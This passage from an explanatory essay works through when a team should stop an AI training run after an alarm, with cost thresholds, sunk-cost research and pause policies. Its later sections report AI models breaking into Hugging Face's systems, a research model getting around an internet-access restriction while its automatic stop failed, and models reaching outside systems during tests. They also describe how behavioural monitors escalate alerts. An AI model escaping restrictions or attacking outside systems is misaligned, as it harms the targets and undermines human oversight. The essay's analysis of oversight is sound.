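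It is just as hard to tell how often a restart was unnecessary, because teams rarely keep training the abandoned branch to see whether it would have recovered. LLM360 did keep training its 65-billion-parameter model for a while after both spikes, but those branches ended well before the full run did.

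## When is it right to continue, and who can stop a run?

When engineers see an odd reading, they usually have to decide what to do before they know its cause. Stopping always delays the run. Continuing does no harm if the run is healthy, but if it is corrupted, the team will have to throw away more training later.

Let $p$ be the probability that the run is corrupted and $S$ the time a stop takes, including diagnosis and restart. Let $L$ be how much more training the team will discard if it continues and discovers the corruption late.

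| | Run is corrupted | Run is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | $S$ | $S$ |
| Continue | $S+L$ | 0 |

A team that carries on with a corrupted run has to stop eventually, so it pays $S$ as well as $L$. The average cost of continuing is therefore $p(S+L)$, and stopping is cheaper when

$$p(S+L) > S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{S}{S+L}.$$

If a stop takes six hours and three days of training are at risk, the threshold is

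$$\frac{6}{6+72} = 7.7\% .$$

$L$ includes only training that takes place after the decision. The team loses the steps between the fault and the alarm whatever it does, so those steps should not affect the choice, and neither should the money already spent.

### From one alarm to two

The alarm in the earlier example catches 90% of corrupted steps and also goes off on one in 1,000 healthy steps. If one step in 100,000 is corrupted, only 0.9% of its alarms are real. Continuing after an alarm loses 78 hours if the alarm is real, which averages out to about 42 minutes per alarm (0.009 × 78 hours). Stopping loses six hours, so the team should continue.

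A second check can reverse this. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of corruption divided by the probability of no corruption. Before the alarm, the odds are about 0.00001. The alarm is 900 times as likely at a corrupted step as at a healthy one (90% against 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 900:

$$0.00001\times 900 = 0.009 .$$

If an independent check with the same error rates also goes off, it multiplies the odds by 900 again:

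$$0.009\times 900 = 8.1, \qquad p = \frac{8.1}{1+8.1} = 89\% .$$

The team would now lose 69 hours on average by continuing, so it should stop. If the second check had found nothing, the probability would have fallen to 0.09%.

Two checks such as the loss and the gradient norm are rarely independent. Suppose the second check goes off at one in ten of the first check's false alarms, instead of one in 1,000. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only nine, which brings the probability to 7.5%, just below the threshold.

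An exact replay is a better second check than another reading from the same step, but a matching replay rules out a fault in the chips, not in the code.

### Where the simple model fails

The formula treats each alarm separately, but weak alarms add up. Suppose several more alarms follow the first, each only twice as likely in a corrupted run as in a healthy one. The probability rises from 0.9% to 1.8%, 3.5%, 6.7% and then 12.6%, so the fourth additional alarm takes it past the threshold. An engineer who judges each alarm alone would dismiss all five. Periods without alarms lower the probability.

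$L$ also depends on how long the corruption would stay hidden. If the team would notice it only after three weeks, the threshold falls to 1.2%. At about four weeks, it falls to 0.9%, and a single alarm from the example would justify a six-hour stop. Meta warned that the effects of subtly wrong gradients can take weeks or months to appear.

Waiting briefly for more evidence risks little training time as long as corruption is unlikely. If the probability of corruption is 0.9%, training for another six hours wastes about three minutes on average. At 89%, it wastes more than five hours on average, almost as much time as a stop would lose.

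The model further assumes that a stop always finds the fault. If it finds the fault only with probability $d$, and the team otherwise restarts and discovers the corruption later, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{S}{d\,(S+L)} .$$

With a 50% chance of success, the threshold doubles to 15%. Replaying 100 steps has only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that affects one step in 1,000, which would raise the threshold to 77%. Stopping the run is therefore a poor way to look for a rare fault unless the team has a better test than replaying the same steps.

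Some corruption isn't worth stopping a run for, even when the team is certain it happened. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, a fault set the model back by at most about 40 steps on average. At 20 seconds per step, that is about 13 minutes of training. If the fault was a one-off and its effects fade, a six-hour stop loses far more training time than it saves. But the experiments used small models, and a chip that has failed once may well fail again.

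Finally, hours of computing don't measure what a corrupted model does to the people who use it. A backdoor may cost almost nothing in training time and do serious harm after release. Suppose continuing with a corrupted run leads on average to later harm that the team considers as bad as losing 1,000 hours of training. The threshold is then

$$\frac{6}{6+72+1000} = 0.56\% ,$$

low enough for the single alarm to justify a stop. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and most teams would struggle to defend any particular number. Still, leaving the harm out amounts to setting it at zero.

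Flaws can also carry over into later models. Anthropic says in the risk section of its IPO filing that models which help build their successors could pass on errors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The spread of goblin mentions through OpenAI's training data was a harmless example.

Harm to users begins only when the model is released, so a team can keep training while it investigates and delay the release until it has an answer. This doesn't work for a model that can do damage during training, for example because it has access to other computers.

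### Responses short of a full stop

A response that loses less training time has a lower threshold. The following table keeps $L$ at three days and assumes the response would fix the problem. It uses about 20 seconds for a step and 10 minutes for a restart, from Meta's large runs, and the K2 Team's interval of 250 steps between checkpoints.

| Response | Time it costs | Worthwhile above | Main weakness |
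|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the step | 20 seconds | 1 in 13,000 | Repeats bugs and mistaken rewards |
| Skip the step | 20 seconds of progress | 1 in 13,000 | Can reject correct updates on rare text |
| Remove a suspect machine and restart | 10 minutes | 0.23% | Helps only with faulty hardware |
| Roll back one checkpoint interval | 1.5 hours | 2.1% | The checkpoint may be corrupted too |
| Stop everything and diagnose | 6 hours | 7.7% | Idles the whole cluster |

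An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time is far too unreliable to justify stopping a run for six hours, but it easily justifies recomputing the step. If it points to a particular machine, it also justifies replacing that machine. Removing a healthy machine by mistake does little harm, as ByteDance's engineers found when they removed machines in groups of eight to get rid of one or two bad ones.

The advantage of starting with the cheap response grows over a whole run. The alarm in the example goes off about 454 times in 450,000 steps, and about four of those alarms are real. Suppose that each corrupted step costs the full 78 hours if the team ignores it. The total costs are then:

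| What the team does at each alarm | Expected cost over the run |
|---|---|
| Stops for six hours | 2,724 hours |
| Carries on | 316 hours |
| Makes a second check that takes 20 seconds, and stops only if that also goes off | 59 hours |

Stopping every time loses the most time, almost four months. The third policy loses 2.5 hours to repeated steps, 25 to stops and 32 to real faults that the second check misses. These totals leave out corrupted steps that never set off the first alarm, which waste the same amount of time under all three policies. The totals also rely on the second check being independent, so a real team would save less.

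A team can also branch a second run from a checkpoint while the main run continues. Repeating 100 steps takes 33 minutes on the whole cluster. On a twelfth of the chips, it takes nearly seven hours and slows the main run by a twelfth for that long, so the test uses the same amount of computing either way. Branching still saves chip time because the main run continues while engineers think between tests, when a full stop would leave every chip idle.

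Branches are more useful for investigating the model than for investigating the chips. Marin's team used them to compare repairs and could discard any branch that failed. But a branch on fewer GPUs won't match the main run bit for bit, and it may not include the defective GPU.

The final choice is how far to roll back, which the formula does not cover. The K2 Team had to roll back 3,500 steps in one case and 500 in another.

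### Does sunk cost explain why teams carry on?

People sometimes continue with a failing project because they have already spent a lot on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company that was developing an aircraft invisible to radar, when a competitor had just brought out a better one. When the company had spent 10 million dollars and the project was 90% complete, 85% of the students chose to spend the rest of the money. Only 17% chose to spend a million dollars on the project when the company had spent nothing on it.

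Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. A university theatre randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay full price or receive a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays during the first half of the season, though all had the same right to attend. In the second half, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Personal responsibility may strengthen the effect. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students divide research money between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier chosen which part to support, and whose choice had turned out badly, gave that part about 13 million of the next 20 million dollars. Students who learned that someone else had made the bad choice gave it about 9 million.

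Later work supports a smaller effect than these results suggest. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated a simple sunk-cost question with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, asking whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. People who imagined they had paid for their ticket were about 0.3 standard deviations more inclined to go than those who imagined it was free. But in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game about digging for treasure and found small, erratic effects.

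In *Preference-Based Escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) offer a competing explanation for the responsibility effect. They argue that people who choose a project usually think it is the better one, and that they keep supporting it more because of this opinion than because they need to justify themselves.

None of these experiments involved people who train large models, and no published study appears to have tested them for sunk-cost effects. The participants were mostly students and volunteers who answered alone, whereas a training team has logs, colleagues who can object and, often, a public record of earlier runs.

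The published cases don't settle the matter either. Marin's team said that starting over would waste 2.7 trillion tokens of training. The team would have had to repeat that training to get back to the same point, so it was a future expense that belongs in the decision, even though it sounds like a sunk cost. The sunk-cost error would be to keep a damaged model because it was expensive, even when a fresh run would reach the goal sooner. One way to check for this error is to ask what a new team would do if it received the latest checkpoint for free.

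Some teams have clearly resisted the effect. SmolLM3's developers discarded a trillion tokens, and Marin's later went back 32,000 steps.

### Deadlines and competition

Competition is a common argument against stopping a run, and it seems strong at first. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that rivals without comparable safety limits may improve their models faster. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, so a month's delay could take up a good part of the period when a model sells best.

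Yet competition does not by itself raise the stopping threshold. If a close competitor makes every hour of delay ten times as harmful, losing six hours and losing 78 hours both become ten times worse. $S$ and $L$ therefore grow by the same factor, and $S/(S+L)$ stays the same.

A fixed deadline is different. Suppose that a six-hour stop would make the team miss a launch date or the end of its reserved cluster time, and that missing it is as bad as losing another 72 hours. Stopping now brings that loss for certain, while continuing brings it only if the run is corrupted. The threshold becomes

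$$\frac{6+72}{6+72+72} = 52\% .$$

The team would then be right to continue even if the chance of corruption were nearly 50%, provided the deadline matters that much and the corrupted model harms nobody afterwards. A deadline the team set for itself is often easier to move than this calculation assumes.

Rent committed for chips is similar to a sunk cost. Anthropic has committed at least 417 billion dollars to chips and servers and must pay it whatever happens to its business. It owes the same rent whether it stops a run or continues. The real loss from stopping is the work the chips would have done, and that loss is smaller if they can do something else in the meantime.

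Competition has also influenced a formal safety policy, though in a rule about releasing models rather than stopping training. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with what it calls critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Most of the stopping rules described so far respond to the loss or the gradient. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), a post written after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, sets out a rule that responds to what a model does. Like the other pauses below, this one concerned model behaviour and security, not a chip's miscalculation.

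Detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

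Under OpenAI's rule, a team has to stop unless it can rule the problem out, whereas an engineer with a loss spike can carry on until the evidence for corruption is strong enough. The stricter rule makes sense if the possible harm is large and happens outside the company, because $S/(S+L)$ is then close to zero. It would make much less sense for the loss alarm in the example, which goes off falsely 450 times in a run.

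The rule also gives people outside the research team a part in the decision. If Staw is right about responsibility, they may find it easier to stop a run they didn't start.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers (inference is running a model to produce text or actions). ByteDance's checks for faulty chips slowed training by less than 1%. The two percentages have different bases, but they suggest that monitoring a model's behaviour adds much more overhead than checking the chips' arithmetic.

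### When the automatic stop failed

No threshold can correct for an automatic stop that fails, as it did in the September incident. On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the run should have stopped about two hours sooner.

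A run may not stop quickly even if the alarm is raised quickly. Teams can test the stop mechanism beforehand by triggering it on an unimportant run, and they can name a person who must confirm that the run has ended.

After stopping that run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet* quotes two conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to validate that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses. Conditions like these help a team resist pressure to restart, because the team sets them before it knows how long they will take to meet.

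Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access. The red-teaming found further weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI will discard the affected model, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg's *OpenAI спря обучението на AI след като модел "избяга"*.

### Pauses that last for weeks

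This was OpenAI's second pause in a few months. The first included two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. If a pause leaves part of the cause in place, the problem can recur, just as it can when a run is restarted with a defective chip still in it.

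Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signals, as well as evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. If so, a mistaken reward corrupted some of the updates.

In its longest known delay, Anthropic put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights. The delay had nothing to do with a model's behaviour. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls this a pause, but the word in the filing is "delayed", so the run may just have started late. Separately, Anthropic suspended some security evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments after models had reached outside systems during tests.

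Lost computing alone could hardly justify stops of this length. For a two-week pause with three days of training at risk, the threshold would be

$$\frac{336}{336+72} = 82\% .$$

The companies must therefore have put a high value on preventing harm outside the run. Also, restoring a checkpoint can undo a bad update but not an attack on another company or the theft of a model.

### Who has the authority

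In an ordinary run, software such as the K2 Team's monitor makes the first decision, and an engineer steps in if that doesn't help. At OpenAI, the on-call teams make the decision after a serious alert. The company's leadership, which also bears the commercial cost, decides on longer stops.

Anthropic's ownership structure is meant to limit the influence of that cost. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. These arrangements could affect a decision about a month's delay, but they can't help much with one due in 30 minutes, which depends on whether the staff on duty may stop an expensive run without asking first.

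*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that US lawmakers are pressing for AI kill switches, and an article published by Rep. Lieu's office discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A legal power to order a stop would still depend on a working mechanism inside the company. It would also do little against silent corruption, because an official would have no reason to give the order until the developer had noticed and reported the fault.
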